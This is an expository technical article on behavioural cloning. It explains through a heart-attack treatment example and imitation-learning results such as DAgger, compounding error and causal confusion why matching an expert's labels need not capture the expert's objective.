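# Behavioural Cloning from Expert Labels and Whether It Captures the Expert's Objective

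## The expert's label, the right answer and the expert's objective

Behavioural cloning trains a computer model to do a task by copying an expert. A developer records what the expert did in many situations, then fits a model to predict the expert's action from the situation. Researchers have used the method to balance poles, fly simulated aircraft and steer a van, and developers of language models use it too, calling it supervised fine-tuning. It is appealing partly because nobody has to write down what the expert was trying to achieve. A model that gives the expert's answers may or may not have captured the expert's aim, and people who disagree about this often mean different things by "captured".

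Behavioural cloning is a kind of supervised learning. In supervised learning, an algorithm receives many inputs, each with a target output called its *label*, and adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs come close to the labels. The model is meant to also do well on inputs outside the training set. In a textbook case, the label is a fact about the input, such as that a photograph shows a cat. The label in behavioural cloning is whatever the expert answered or did, and the expert may have been wrong.

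### A doctor deciding whether to treat

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) uses the example of an emergency doctor who must decide from a patient's records and test results whether to treat for a heart attack. Three parts of this example are easy to confuse. The *expert's label* is the doctor's decision, "treat" or "don't treat". The *right answer* is whether the patient was having a heart attack. The *objective* is what the doctor was trying to achieve, which here is determined by how bad a missed heart attack is compared with a needless treatment. A hospital's files would contain the decision for every patient and the eventual diagnosis for many of them, but would not normally contain the objective.

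An objective can be written as a *loss*, which measures how bad each kind of error is, or as a *reward*, which measures how good each outcome is. For the doctor, the two differ only in sign, so a low average loss is a high average reward. Writers tend to use losses for one-off decisions and rewards for tasks with many steps, such as driving.

In this literature, an *expert* is whoever or whatever supplies the labels. The expert may be wrong and need not be human. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) also allows for a scripted controller or an already trained model. A *demonstration* is a recording of the expert at work. For the doctor, that is one patient's file together with the decision; for a driver, it might be a whole trip, frame by frame, with the steering angle at each moment. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability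 for each action, in every situation. The doctor has a policy, perhaps without being able to state it. The *clone*, the model that behavioural cloning produces, has its own policy. *Agreement* is the share of inputs on which the doctor and the clone give the same label.

Santana writes that cloning assumes the expert acts optimally. Training does not use that assumption, and the same steps would run equally well on a careless doctor's decisions. The assumption matters after training, when someone decides whether a good copy of the expert is worth having.

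The word "loss" can also be confusing, because training minimises a different loss, which measures the mismatch between the clone's output and the doctor's label. Harm to patients affects this training loss only through the decisions the doctor made. Suppose the doctor sends home a patient who turns out to be having a heart attack. A clone that outputs "don't treat" for this patient has a perfect training loss, and a clone that outputs "treat" incurs a penalty, although the doctor would certainly have preferred "treat" on hearing the diagnosis.

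### The threshold rule

There are four combinations of decision and diagnosis, so the doctor's loss seems to need four numbers. Laidlaw and Russell show that one is enough. Take some costs in arbitrary units: 0 for leaving a patient without an attack alone, 1 for treating that patient needlessly, 2 for an attack that the doctor treats (still a bad event) and 11 for an attack that the doctor misses. The doctor has no control over who is having an attack, only over what happens next. Needless treatment makes things worse by 1 unit, and a miss makes things worse by 9. Dividing both by their sum gives 0.1 and 0.9. Any set of four costs reduces in the same way to a single number *c*, as long as a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one:

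| | Patient is having a heart attack | Patient is not |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor treats | 0 | *c* |
| Doctor does not treat | 1 − *c* | 0 |

The reduction doesn't change any decision, because it only rescales the average loss and shifts it by a constant. The higher a doctor's *c*, the more the doctor worries about needless treatment relative to missed attacks.

Let *q* be the probability that this patient is having an attack, given everything the doctor can observe. Treating incurs a loss of *c* if there is no attack, so its expected loss is (1 − *q*)*c*. Not treating incurs a loss of 1 − *c* if there is an attack, so its expected loss is *q*(1 − *c*). Treating is at least as good when (1 − *q*)*c* ≤ *q*(1 − *c*). The *qc* terms cancel, so the doctor should **treat when *q* ≥ *c***.

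Suppose a doctor with *c* = 0.1 sees a patient with *q* = 0.15. Treating has an expected loss of 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.085, and not treating has one of 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135, so the doctor treats. About 85 of every hundred such patients will turn out not to have had a heart attack. The label "treat" therefore differs from the right answer for most of them, even though the doctor made no mistake by the standard of the objective. A colleague with *c* = 0.2 could agree on the 15% and send the same patient home, because the expected loss is then 0.17 for treating and 0.12 for not treating. The clone would get opposite labels from two competent doctors who agree on the facts.

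So a label combines a judgement about the patient with a judgement about which errors are worse. The rule is also an ideal, since real doctors do not compute *q* and can misjudge it. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) studied a related decision, whom to test for a heart attack, and found that doctors test some patients too much and others too little. Incentives alone do not easily explain this, because a change in *c* would push a doctor towards either more testing or less. The pattern suggests that doctors rank patients wrongly. The study also found suggestive evidence that they use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to salient symptoms such as chest pain.

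An expert's labelling mistake is a *systematic error* if someone could predict it from the input, and a *random error* if nobody could, as with a slip at the end of a long shift. Both kinds end up in the training data as ordinary labels, with nothing to mark them as mistakes.

### What it could mean to capture the objective

Laidlaw and Russell give several reasons for wanting *c* even when a good copy of the decisions is available. Knowing the trade-off helps predict what the doctor would do in an unfamiliar setting. It also lets a hospital check whether its doctors weigh errors as the medical guidelines recommend. Where the doctor falls short of the objective, knowing the trade-off allows a search for a better policy instead of reproducing the shortfall. These uses have different requirements, and the phrase "captures the objective" likewise has at least three meanings.

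Usually the claim is that the model *behaves as the objective requires* in new cases. The measure of this is its average loss, by the doctor's own loss function, on patients outside the training data. Suppose the hospital replaces its blood test with a more sensitive one, so that a reading that used to go with a 15% chance of an attack now goes with a 4% chance. A doctor with *c* = 0.1 who knows about the new test stops treating patients with that reading. A clone that has learned to go from the reading to "treat" still treats them, though treating now has an expected loss of 0.096 and not treating one of 0.036. The doctor's objective hasn't changed, but the same reading now indicates a lower risk. This is a case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs in the training data and those the model meets in use. Without such a shift, the clone might have worked well for years.

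A different claim is that someone can *read the objective out of the model*, from its outputs or its internal workings. For the doctor's clone, this would mean estimating *c*. An analyst who knows *q* for each patient can look for the point at which the clone's output switches to "treat". Under the right conditions that point reveals *c*, as the field of inverse decision theory sets out to prove. This can work even if the clone doesn't store *c*, because a perfect copy of the doctor's decisions carries the same evidence about *c* as the decisions themselves, and the analyst's knowledge of *q* comes from outside the clone. The estimate of *c* still applies after the blood test changes: 4% is below 0.1, so the answer is "don't treat".

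The strongest claim is that the model itself *pursues the objective*. To do so, it would have to choose actions because of their outcomes, and switch to other means when the usual ones stopped working. A printed table with "treat" written beside certain readings could match the doctor on every patient in the hospital and let an analyst work out *c*, without pursuing anything. A model could also pursue some other objective, such as the doctor's approval, and give the doctor's labels for as long as both objectives led to the same ones.

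Evidence for one of these claims can be almost useless for another. A low error rate on new patients from the same hospital supports the claim about behaviour, at least for that hospital, but doesn't show how the model works internally. A theorem on recovering *c* from decisions supports the claim about reading out the objective, but doesn't help predict what the clone will do after the blood test changes. Showing that a model pursues an objective requires evidence about its internal workings, or about what it does when its usual actions no longer produce the usual results.

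### The first clones

Donald Michie, an artificial intelligence researcher at Edinburgh, traced the idea, which is older than its name, to *Man-Machine Co-operation on a Learning Task* (Chambers and Michie, 1969). The task was to keep a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Their program sorted situations into "boxes" and, in each box, made the decision that a person's past choices favoured on balance. Michie recalls in *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* that the two had argued such a copy could outperform its trainer. A person's performance varies even within one situation, and the program averages out the mistakes.

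Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, gives a later date, crediting the first demonstration to Michie, Michael Bain and Jean Hayes-Michie in 1990, again on pole balancing. The dates probably differ because Sammut was referring to programs that turn recordings into explicit rules. Such programs were meant for skills that people use without thinking and so cannot explain, which is why the researcher asks the operator for a demonstration rather than an explanation.

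ALVINN was a neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. The first paper on it was Pomerleau's *ALVINN*, which a technical report of January 1989 records as a talk in Denver in November 1988. Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 simulated road images, each labelled with the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. These labels were right answers and involved no expert, so people are wrong to cite the paper, as they often do, as the start of learning to drive from a human. Pomerleau mentions training on a human driver only as a hope for the future, and warns that the network would also need to see how to recover from mistakes.

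About two years later, Pomerleau used a human driver's steering as the labels in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* and then in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. A person drove at about four miles per hour for some five minutes while the network learned to match camera images to steering directions. A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings didn't show how to recover from drifting. To supply examples, Pomerleau shifted each image sideways in software to make 14 more, as if the van had drifted, and adjusted the driver's steering direction to suit each one. Pomerleau calculated these extra labels from an assumption about where on the road the van should be, and so specified part of the objective by hand.

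In the best-known work on rules, Sammut, Michie and two colleagues (1992) recorded three people flying a simulated aircraft 30 times each, about 90,000 control events in all, and used a standard program to turn the logs into decision trees. They built separate trees for each pilot because people fly the same flight plan differently. For example, one holds altitude with the throttle and another with the elevators. The resulting rules could be very simple. One pilot's take-off rule for the elevators amounted to pulling the nose up whenever its angle was small and the plane was moving. The rule did not include altitude, even though gaining altitude is the purpose of the manoeuvre. Bain and Sammut (1999), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, note that such clones can work with "no representation of goals", and that they can fail entirely in situations outside their training data. In the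 1992 study, the researchers themselves had divided the flight into seven stages, each with its own goal, and hand-written code decided when to move from one stage to the next.

Michie also describes a pole-balancing clone that scored poorly, though he gives no figures. In this version of the task, the player earned points chiefly by moving the cart back and forth across the middle of the track. The clone, built from an expert's recorded play, stayed close to the middle as the expert did and balanced the pole more steadily. But the expert's wobbles and corrections had carried the cart across the middle, and the clone had averaged them out, as the 1969 argument said a good copy should. Michie wrote that nobody had told the clone "what else besides mimicry is the object of its exercise".

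## Behavioural cloning as a baseline, and what agreement with the expert guarantees

The training loss defines exactly the mimicry that Michie complained about, and the choice of loss determines what an ideal clone would be. A short derivation then shows how much a close match to the expert guarantees about performance on the expert's objective.

### From recorded decisions to a clone

The doctor's files contain one pair of input and label per patient, while a driver's trip contains thousands. In Santana's procedure, the developer splits all the trips into single moments and shuffles them, treating each as independent of the one before. The developer also holds some pairs back for testing. It is best to hold back whole patients or whole trips, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and a model could do well on a test frame by having memorised its neighbour during training.

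The model, usually a neural network, takes an input *x* and outputs a probability *m*(*a* | *x*) for each possible label *a*. The aim is to find the model under which the recorded labels would have been most probable. The probability of all the labels together is a product with one factor per pair, which for a large dataset is an inconveniently tiny number. Developers therefore take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and flip the sign to get something to minimise. Averaged over the *n* pairs, this is the *negative log-likelihood*, or *log loss*:

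log loss = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *m*(*aᵢ* | *xᵢ*)

If the clone gave a probability of 90% to what the doctor did, that patient adds 0.11 to the sum. At 50% the patient adds 0.69, and at 1% the patient adds 4.6, so confident mismatches increase the sum a lot.

Training starts from arbitrary values for the numbers inside the model. At each step, the computer takes a small batch of pairs, calculates how a slight change in each number would affect the loss, and moves every number a little in the direction that lowers it. After many passes through the data, the developer runs the clone on the held-out pairs and reports the log loss, the agreement or both. An agreement figure means little without something to compare it with, because if the doctor treats 5% of patients, a model that never treats anyone agrees with the doctor 95% of the time.

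### The ideal clone

Suppose doctors treat 70% of the patients with a particular set of test results, and nothing in the files distinguishes these patients from the other 30%. A clone that gives "treat" a probability of *m* for every patient with these results has an average log loss of −0.7 ln *m* − 0.3 ln(1 − *m*). The loss is 0.69 at *m* = 0.5, 0.61 at *m* = 0.7 and 0.76 at *m* = 0.9. It is lowest at *m* = 0.7, where its derivative, −0.7/*m* + 0.3/(1 − *m*), is zero.

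The same holds for any number of labels. If the expert gives label *a* with probability *p*(*a*), the average log loss on that input splits into two parts:

−Σ *p*(*a*) ln *m*(*a*) = −Σ *p*(*a*) ln *p*(*a*) + Σ *p*(*a*) ln [*p*(*a*)/*m*(*a*)]

The first sum on the right doesn't depend on the clone. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when the clone's probabilities equal the expert's. So with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the ideal clone reproduces the expert's distribution of labels for each input. Its log loss can still be above zero; in the example, the minimum is 0.61 because the doctors are inconsistent.

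Neither the right answer nor the objective appears in this formula. The 70% is the chance that a doctor would treat such a patient, whose chance of a heart attack might be 15%. This could happen if the doctor with *c* = 0.1 saw 70% of these patients and the colleague with *c* = 0.2 saw the rest. At a 15% risk, the first would treat all of them and the second none, so the ideal clone's 70% would reflect how the hospital assigned patients and match neither doctor. The ideal clone also depends on what the files contain. If a doctor reacted to a patient's pallor and nobody recorded it, the clone can only average over pale patients and others with the same results.

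The developer still has to decide how the clone should choose a label from its probabilities. If it samples labels in proportion to those probabilities, it reproduces the doctors' mix of decisions. If it always outputs the most probable label, it treats every one of these patients, which is a different policy from the one in the data. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, developers often minimise the squared difference from the expert's action instead, and the ideal output is then the expert's average action. This average can be a bad choice. For example, if half of the drivers steer left around a fallen tree and half steer right, a clone that outputs their average steering angle drives into the tree.

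### Why cloning is the baseline

A developer who has the pairs can start training at once, without assigning a value to *c* or letting a half-trained model treat patients. The eventual diagnoses can be missing, as they will be for some patients whom the doctor sent home. The developer also doesn't need a theory of how the doctor thinks or errs, which methods for inferring an objective require.

*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) places cloning in a wider family of methods, in which a model learns to predict the solutions to similar optimisation problems instead of solving each one from scratch. A developer can train the model on known solutions, as in cloning, or on the objective itself. Training on solutions avoids evaluating the objective, which may be slow or complicated. It also uses good answers that somebody has already found, whereas training on the objective can get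 stuck at a poor one. However, solutions can be hard to obtain, an input may have several, and two errors of the same size can differ greatly in how much harm they do. With *c* = 0.1, a missed attack is nine times as bad as a needless treatment, but the log loss penalises a mismatch in either direction by the same formula.

A method more elaborate than behavioural cloning has to justify its extra requirements, which it could do with a lower loss on new patients, better decisions after the blood test changes, or an estimate of *c* that would otherwise be unavailable. A fair comparison gives both methods the same inputs, expert labels, kind of model and tuning effort. If the new method also uses a simulator or the right answers, the comparison measures the value of those as well.

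Poorly tuned baselines can be very weak. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, trained clones on simulated robot-arm tasks and found that rescaling the inputs could change the success rate substantially, even though it neither adds nor removes information. Success also kept rising with network size, up to about half a billion parameters, on tasks where the clone received the objects' positions directly instead of images. A researcher who gave a new method well-scaled inputs and a large network, but gave cloning neither, would get an impressive result that didn't come from the method.

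### What agreement guarantees for a single decision

Suppose that the clone and the doctor disagree on a share *ε* of patients, and that on any one patient the worse decision costs at most *M* more than the better one. Where the clone and the doctor agree, they incur the same expected loss. Where they disagree, the clone's can be higher by at most *M*. Averaging over all patients gives

**clone's average loss ≤ doctor's average loss + *Mε***

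For the doctor with *c* = 0.1, *M* is 0.9, the loss from missing an attack. A clone with 98% agreement therefore has an average loss at most 0.018 above the doctor's. In the worst case, the 2% of patients on whom they disagree are all having attacks that the doctor would have treated and the clone misses. If only 2% of a hospital's patients are having heart attacks, the clone could miss every one. 98% agreement is reassuring only when *Mε* is small compared with the losses at stake.

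The log loss connects to this bound when the expert always gives the same label for the same input. A clone that samples its label from its predicted probabilities then disagrees with the expert with probability 1 − *m*, where *m* is the probability it gave to the expert's label. Since 1 − *m* is never more than −ln *m*, the disagreement rate can't exceed the average log loss, so a log loss of 0.02 guarantees at least 98% agreement.

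With an inconsistent expert, agreement is too strict a test. Two doctors who each treat 70% of a group at random disagree on 42% of it but have the same expected loss. The same derivation works if we redefine *ε* as the average *total variation distance* between the clone's and the expert's distributions, which for two labels is the difference between their probabilities of "treat".

The bound holds for any objective. In the scaled units, *M* is never more than 1 for any *c*, so a hospital that doesn't know how its doctors weigh errors can still limit the extra loss to *ε*. The bound also holds for objectives the doctor never had. If treating a patient costs £1,000 more than not treating one, 98% agreement limits the difference in average spending to £20 per patient, even if the doctor has never thought about money. This generality makes the guarantee useful, but it also means that high agreement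 is no evidence that the clone has learned the doctor's objective rather than another one. Of the three claims that "capture" can mean, the bound supports only the one about behaviour.

Even that support is limited, because the *ε* in the bound applies to the inputs the clone will receive in use, while the developer estimates it from held-out past cases. If past and future cases come from the same distribution, the estimate is subject only to sampling error. With 20 disagreements among 1,000 held-out patients, the true rate is probably between 1% and 3%. After the change of blood test, the old estimate no longer applies to new patients, and two rules that agreed on every past case may now give different answers. Disagreements may also be concentrated in one group. If 4% of patients have an unusual presentation, a clone with 98% overall agreement could disagree with the doctor on half of them.

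The guarantee is also only relative to the expert, but small flaws in the expert may matter little. Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, trained models to assign arriving patients to physicians by copying an optimisation program. Letting the program stop within 2% of the best possible solution roughly halved the computation and gave results comparable to those from near-optimal demonstrations. The inequality also limits how much a clone can outperform its expert, so a clone that does much better, as some do, must disagree with the expert fairly often.

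### When one error leads to another

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that cloning can be far less reliable when actions affect later situations, because the clone's own actions can take it to situations that the expert never visited. For example, a driver's steering determines what the driver sees a moment later, whereas a doctor's decision about one patient has little effect on who the next patient is.

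Their bound applies to a task of *T* steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Let *ε* be the clone's average error rate per step in the situations that the *expert* encounters. Until its first error, the clone follows the expert's path, so the chance that the first error comes at a given step is no higher than the error rate at that step. After that error, the clone may face unfamiliar situations and incur the full cost of 1 at each remaining step, which adds at most *T* in total. The error rates at the *T* steps add up to *Tε*, so the expected extra cost is at most *εT*².

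With *ε* = 0.01 and *T* = 100, the bound is 100. That is also the maximum total cost of a 100-step task, so 99% agreement guarantees nothing about the clone's cost. If errors had no effect on later inputs, the extra cost would be at most 1. The actual extra cost depends on the task. On a mountain road where any steering error puts the car in a ditch for the rest of the trip, a clone with a constant 1% error rate would spend about 37 of the 100 steps in the ditch on average. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would reduce this to about 5 steps, which is still about 50 times the 0.1 expected if errors had no effect on later inputs.

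Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that quadratic growth does occur in some problems, so nobody can improve the general bound by more than a constant factor. They also derive a bound of *uTε*, which depends on how easily the expert could recover from an error. Here *ε* is the error rate in the situations that the *clone* reaches, and *u* is the most that one error would add to the total cost if the expert took over immediately afterwards. *u* is small on a wide, empty road, where the expert would be back in lane within a few steps, but it can be nearly *T* on the mountain road.

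This second bound suggests a remedy, which is to train the clone on the situations it gets itself into. Pomerleau's shifted road images were a handmade version of that idea. Ross and colleagues proposed a general procedure called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a clone on the recordings.
2. Let the clone do the task, and record the situations it reaches.
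3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the expert's answers to the earlier data, and train a new clone on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the clone that performs best in validation.

In a variant, the expert takes some of the actions during data collection, so that a poor early clone doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better one would never meet. After enough rounds, roughly proportional to *uT*, one of the clones has an extra cost of about *uTε* plus a constant. Here *ε* is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected, so the model must be able to imitate the expert in those situations too.

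Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that a badly steered kart falls off. A human expert supplied the steering, and all the methods used the same simple linear controller. Extra laps of the expert's driving didn't improve the ordinary clone, because the laps were very similar and hardly ever showed a recovery. DAgger, with one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, produced a clone that almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The ordinary clone often got stuck against obstacles because it had no examples of getting free. More expert data again didn't help, but the DAgger clones learned to get free.

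The third test was reading handwritten words one letter at a time, with the previous guess as an extra input. Ordinary cloning got 83.6% of the letters right and DAgger 85.5%. The DAgger paper notes that the previous guess is only a small part of the input here, so an error has a limited effect on later guesses. DAgger's gains can also be small in more practical tasks. In the patient-assignment problem, Gawas and colleagues found that DAgger helped mainly when the expert had information that the clone would not have when deployed. With other experts, ordinary cloning already generalised well.

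DAgger also loses much of cloning's convenience, because it requires letting an imperfect clone act and having an expert available to label the results. For example, a driver could watch a video of a car leaving the road and say how they would have steered, which is feasible but tedious, but it is harder to justify letting the car leave the road to record the video.

### Longer tasks need not be harder

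The *εT*² bound takes the error rate as given, but that rate depends on the demonstrations, and longer demonstrations contain more examples. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis by Foster and colleagues, which showed that a clone trained to minimise log loss may suffer no penalty for longer tasks. The analysis measures the mismatch between clone and expert over whole runs instead of single steps.

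A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose the expert follows one of a million candidate rules, each of which gives a definite action in every situation. The developer records 1,000 runs and picks any rule that matches all of them. A rule that would depart from the expert somewhere in more than 2% of runs has a chance below 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion, of matching all 1,000. Even with a million candidates, the chance that any such rule matches them all is at most about 0.2%. The clone therefore almost certainly repeats the expert's entire run at least 98% of the time, whether runs last 10 steps or 10,000.

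The extra cost is then at most 2% of the maximum cost of a run. If only the final outcome matters, that maximum is the same for short and long tasks. If every step can cost up to 1, the extra cost is at most 0.02*T*, which grows linearly with *T* rather than quadratically. This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, because a clone that departs from the expert in so few runs has a tiny error rate per step. The argument requires the expert's actual rule to be among the candidates and to stay the same at every step. If the expert could use a different rule at each step, the number of candidates would grow rapidly with *T* and the advantage would disappear. Human drivers are unlikely to satisfy either condition exactly.

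### Steering angles are never exactly right

The argument also assumes that the clone can match the expert's action exactly. This is realistic when the action is "treat" or "don't treat", or the next word in a sentence, but not when it is a steering angle of 3.2174 degrees. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a model can learn a smooth function from *n* perfect examples with an error of around 1/*n* and still be slightly wrong on essentially every new input. Agreement is then zero and *ε* is 1, however small the errors are. Rounding the angles to whole degrees would restore agreement, but the rounding errors could themselves build up.

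Simchowitz and colleagues prove that tiny errors can have large effects even in a stable system, where the effect of a nudge dies away by itself. They construct stable systems with smooth, predictable experts in which the errors of any similarly smooth and predictable clone can grow by a factor of at least 1.05 per step, up to a ceiling. At 1.05 per step, an initial error grows about 130-fold over 100 steps and about 17,000-fold over 200.

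The construction uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system steady but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell the two systems apart. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but a poor imitation of either expert. A clone that imitates well therefore risks amplifying its errors in one of the two systems. In a simulation of such a system, even random control signals eventually did better than all the trained clones.

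The result covers any method that learns from demonstrations alone and outputs a simple policy of this kind, including methods that infer a reward and even ones that receive the true reward. A method that recovers the expert's objective perfectly would thus have no automatic advantage over cloning here, because it would still lack information about how the system responds. These are worst cases, however, and the paper also identifies ways to avoid them. Ordinary cloning works if the expert's demonstrations are varied enough to cover situations near the usual path. More complicated policies can also avoid the worst case, for example by committing to several actions at a time (*action chunking*) or by using *diffusion* models, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise.

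### Imitation loss and success on the task

A clone may still perform well when the guarantees above fail. In practice, developers use the loss on held-out demonstrations, the *validation loss*, to judge which clone is best. They often stop training when this loss starts to rise, a sign that the model is memorising the training data.

Park and Levine found in October 2026 that this can be bad advice. As experts, they wrote programs that move a simulated robot arm somewhat as people do, with varied smooth motions and occasional mistakes and recoveries. Their main cloning method was *flow matching*, a relative of diffusion that is standard in large robot systems. On two tasks, success held steady or kept rising long after the validation loss began to worsen. The clone with the lowest validation loss succeeded much less often than the one at the end of training.

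Part of the explanation may be that the flow-matching loss measures how well the model refines noise, and not directly how close the finished action is to the expert's. The error in the finished action tracked success better, but it levelled off while success kept rising. Even for the doctor's clone, the loss can differ between models that copy the decisions equally well. Suppose two clones both agree with the doctor on 95% of patients, but one always gives its preferred label a probability of 90% and the other 99.9%. Their log losses are 0.22 and 0.35.

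Other results are harder to explain. Clones trained on 10,000 demonstrations did slightly better than clones trained on 30,000 or 50,000 from the same source, and making the networks four times as large didn't remove the difference. Adding a record of recent events to the clone's input lowered its loss but could also lower its success, even with an unlimited supply of fresh demonstrations. Researchers have long suspected that such a clone learns to repeat its previous action, which is nearly always a good prediction of the expert's next one. Park and Levine also suggest that a clone that has memorised its data may stay close to a recorded motion and so avoid drifting into unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this directly.

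Action chunking helped greatly, as the work on continuous actions would suggest. Clones that chose one action at a time failed almost completely on two tasks where clones that committed to 25 actions at a time did well. But compounding error doesn't seem to be the whole reason, because a clone that chose every action separately, from a randomly chosen recent observation, also did well. The programs followed plans that lasted many steps, and a single observation doesn't reveal the plan. When Park and Levine made the programs pick a new plan at every step, the advantage of chunking shrank but did not vanish.

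The experts in these experiments were programs and the arm was simulated, but there is also some evidence from physical robots. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compared validation figures with 930 trials on a low-cost arm. Across 70 training runs, the loss and the error in the robot's actions moved in opposite directions for diffusion and flow-matching clones, so the two usual measures would lead to different choices of clone.

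Park and Levine found that a different error measure followed success more closely than the error on held-out demonstrations did. They let each clone act, had the expert program produce a fresh plan in every situation the clone reached, and compared that plan with what the clone did. Like DAgger, this measure requires an expert who can respond to the clone's own situations, so a developer who has only recordings can't calculate it. The measure is unnecessary for the doctor's clone as long as the clone's decisions don't affect which patients arrive, because the held-out patients are then a fair sample of those it will see.

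## Why the same labels fit different rules and objectives

A clone could match the doctor on every held-out patient and still follow a different rule from the doctor's. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Developers score a clone only on whether it gives the expert's labels, for inputs like those in the training data.
2. Several rules give those labels, and several objectives would lead a competent expert to choose them.
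3. Some of these rules and objectives disagree about cases that matter.

If the premises are true, we can't tell from a perfect score whether the clone has learned the expert's objective. The clone may have the right rule, but it would score just as well with one of the wrong ones.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem for machine learning in general. Two versions of a network can do equally well on the training data but differ on later inputs. Which version a developer gets depends partly on chance, such as the random numbers that training starts from, and partly on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a model and its training method to settle on some rules rather than others that fit the data equally well.

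### Two cases with the doctor

Suppose the hospital's files contain only clear cases, in which the patient's probability of a heart attack, *q*, was either below 0.05 or above 0.6. The doctor treated only the high-risk patients. Any *c* from 0.05 to 0.6 leads to these decisions. If *c* is 0.05, a missed attack is 19 times as bad as a needless treatment, but if *c* is 0.6, it is only two-thirds as bad.

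Then a patient arrives with *q* = 0.3. Under the threshold rule, the doctor should treat this patient if *c* = 0.1 but not if *c* = 0.5. A million more clear cases wouldn't reveal which is right. The clone will still output something. Most models would switch from "don't treat" to "treat" somewhere in the gap, but the switching point would depend on the model and on where the clear cases happened to lie, not on how the doctor weighs errors.

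Now suppose that everyone knows the doctor's *c* is 0.1. The doctor treats all patients with a certain chest pain, because 20% of them are having a heart attack. Then a virus that causes the same pain starts spreading, and the share having a heart attack falls to 5%. As with the new blood test, a doctor who knows about the change stops treating these patients, while a clone that sees only the symptom continues. "Treat this symptom" and "treat when the risk is at least 10%" produced the same labels until the virus arrived.

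The clone makes this mistake because it is missing the new figure of 5%. A model with the doctor's objective, *c* = 0.1, written into it would make the same mistake if it still put the risk at 20%. Knowing *c* does make the mistake easier to fix, because someone can re-estimate the risk from recent diagnoses and keep the threshold, whereas the clone needs new decisions from a doctor who knows about the virus.

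### Clones that learn the wrong rule

The wrong rule in both of these cases was a sensible reading of the files, but clones can also learn rules that no expert would consider. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that can see the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on, because the light predicts the driver's braking very well. When the clone drives, the light stays off until the clone brakes, and the clone doesn't brake because the light is off. If the developer hides the dashboard, the clone has to look at the road instead, and it drives better.

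This is *causal confusion*, in which the clone relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot learning to make coffee in a kitchen where the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot could learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which would work until somebody moved the bowl. The doctor's clone could make a similar mistake if the files include a cardiac bed that the doctor books after deciding to treat. The booking predicts the decision almost perfectly, so the clone could learn to rely on it. Once the clone makes the decisions, no doctor has booked a bed, so it would send every patient home.

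de Haan and colleagues tested for causal confusion in five simulated tasks, including the video game *Pong*. Some clones received the expert's previous action as an extra input, which in the video games was a small number on the screen. Others had the same kind of network and the same demonstrations, but no information about the previous action. All of them had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the clones without the extra input approached the expert's score. The clones with it needed many more demonstrations or never got there. In *Pong*, the clone with the extra input had the lower validation loss and played worse. Copying the previous action predicts the expert well, but once the clone is in control, that action is the clone's own, and a mistake can perpetuate itself.

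The extra input in these tests was artificial, but a record of the recent past is a natural input for a driving system. The paper reproduces results by Wang and colleagues from a realistic driving game. A clone that saw the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't, but it drove only about half as far. It also needed 2.9 interventions on average, compared with 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4, though collision counts varied a lot. Park and Levine's results with a record of recent events fit the same pattern.

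Some researchers do not accept the causal explanation and blame distribution shift instead, as Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a rule like "brake when the light is on" fails only once the clone is driving. Under either explanation, the worse clone scored better on held-out demonstrations. Guo and colleagues also mention recent robot models that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Researchers have mostly fixed such cases one at a time, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another, except for the labour-intensive option of asking the expert for more labels, as in DAgger.

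As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can ignore any chosen subset of its inputs. With *n* inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, and each gives a different policy. The developer looks for the right subset by letting the policies act and comparing their total rewards, or by asking the expert about situations where the policies disagree most. Comparing rewards took only tens of runs on the two simplest tasks. Asking the expert also worked on those tasks, but not on the video games.

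*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a simpler method that needs only recorded demonstrations, but the developer has to know in advance that the previous action is the misleading input. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where the expert was looking. All of these methods use something beyond the pairs of input and label: a reward, more of the expert's time, a suspicion about which input is misleading, or a record of the expert's gaze.

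### The agent that followed its partner

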